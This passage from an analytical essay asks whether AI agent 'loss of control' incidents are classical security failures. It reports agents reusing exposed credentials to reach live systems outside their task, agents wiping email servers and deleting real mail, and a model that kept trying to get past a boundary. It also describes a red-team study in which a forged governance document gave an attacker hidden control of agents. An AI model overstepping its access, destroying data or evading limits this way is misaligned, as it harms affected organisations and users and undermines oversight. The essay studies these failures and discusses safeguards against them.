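The best illustration comes from an advisory by CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency team, which The New Indian Express describes. AI companies had told the team that their models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and testing. The agents used credentials and connection settings left exposed in code and configuration files, and they rediscovered and reused the same credentials in separate operations. None of the organisations seems to have noticed.

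Any security auditor would recognise an exposed password as a lapse. But this case was unusual because a program found and used the password during another task, without anyone directing the program to those systems. That makes the familiar lapse more dangerous, as it did with the forgotten token at PocketOS.

American agencies now make a similar distinction. Eurasia Review reports that on 16 October 2026 the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance on *control incidents*. These are significant actions in which a highly capable agent breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight without direction from an operator or an adversary. The distinction helps investigators, who look for an intruder after a break-in but need the agent's task, its logs and the limits set for it after a control incident.

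The strongest reply from those who consider the failures classical is that the trigger is old too. Criminals have long used programs that search public code for passwords. Morris meant his worm only to measure the size of the network, but he lost control of it and it reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time. That is a good reason not to treat loss of control as unprecedented. But the password scanners were written to find passwords and the worm was written to spread, while the agents in the Indian cases had other tasks.

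The Foundation for American Innovation calls the Hugging Face attack a *normal accident*, a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. By "normal" Perrow meant inevitable. He argued in 1984 that complex technological systems will have accidents even under flawless management. If he was right, ordinary safeguards will sometimes fail however well people set them up.

Nageswaran, in *AI does not know what it doesn’t know*, also starts from Perrow but argues that agents fail in unfamiliar ways. He cites *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and command-line access. They succeeded in 11 documented cases. Agents wiped email servers and disclosed medical records, and a fake governance document gave an attacker hidden control over several sessions. Nageswaran stresses that nobody predicted these failures.

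The other side's best reply is that some of the hazards are new, and they do seem to be. A model that follows instructions in a document can be attacked in a way that has no exact counterpart in a spreadsheet program. But it is too strong to say that nobody predicted the failures, since researchers had already demonstrated planted instructions in 2023, and forging a document is a very old way to deceive an organisation.

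Almost any failure looks classical if it is described loosely enough. When OpenClaw compacted its conversation, it lost the user's instruction, much as a worker might forget to pass on a warning at a shift handover. This comparison is useful because it suggests a remedy that would work, which is to keep the instruction somewhere that doesn't depend on the handover. Calling a failure classical adds little when the comparison suggests no remedy.

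### Whether the present safeguards will last

Others think what happens next matters more than whether the failures are called classical. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* reports that AI safety researchers largely see the incidents as a crisis of alignment that will worsen as agents learn to reason covertly, while security practitioners largely see them as the result of companies skipping basic precautions.

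The essay agrees with the practitioners that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but it denies that controlling agents is just a matter of applying 30-year-old security methods. In its view, control will keep working as agents improve only if people invest in better methods, turn existing research into usable tools, and change organisations so that staff use them. This is a shift in emphasis from the 2025 essay, which expected existing techniques to carry over and new ones to follow as adoption grew.

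The two camps can also agree about responsibility, since both Montel and AI as Normal Technology argue that developers should be liable for what their agents do. A zoo that leaves a cage open is responsible for what follows, even if nobody knew the tiger would try to get out.

The strongest objection to setting the label aside is that forecasts of future harm depend on its cause. If agents do harm mainly because they miss hazards, better models should do less of it, as when Claude Sonnet 5.5 avoided the iCloud deletion. But if agents do harm by searching for ways around limits, better models will find more of them. OpenAI has reported that a newer model kept trying to get past a boundary where earlier models had stopped. A company that doesn't know which cause dominates can't tell whether its next model will need fewer safeguards or stronger ones.

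One answer is to measure coverage directly. Wang and colleagues estimate that running all their replays on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47, so a vendor could repeat them before every release and catch a decline without settling its cause. This would work for known hazards but would miss a route that no earlier agent had found, which is the main worry if the agents are searching.

Low-stakes testing has a similar weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations will give a system consequential work only after it has proved reliable in less critical settings. But OpenClaw had worked for weeks in a test inbox before it deleted real mail.

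Some safeguards should remain effective longer than others as agents improve. Filters that match a command's wording will probably get weaker, while a credential without the right to delete gives a more capable agent no extra power. That agent may still find a different credential or a flaw in the service that checks credentials.
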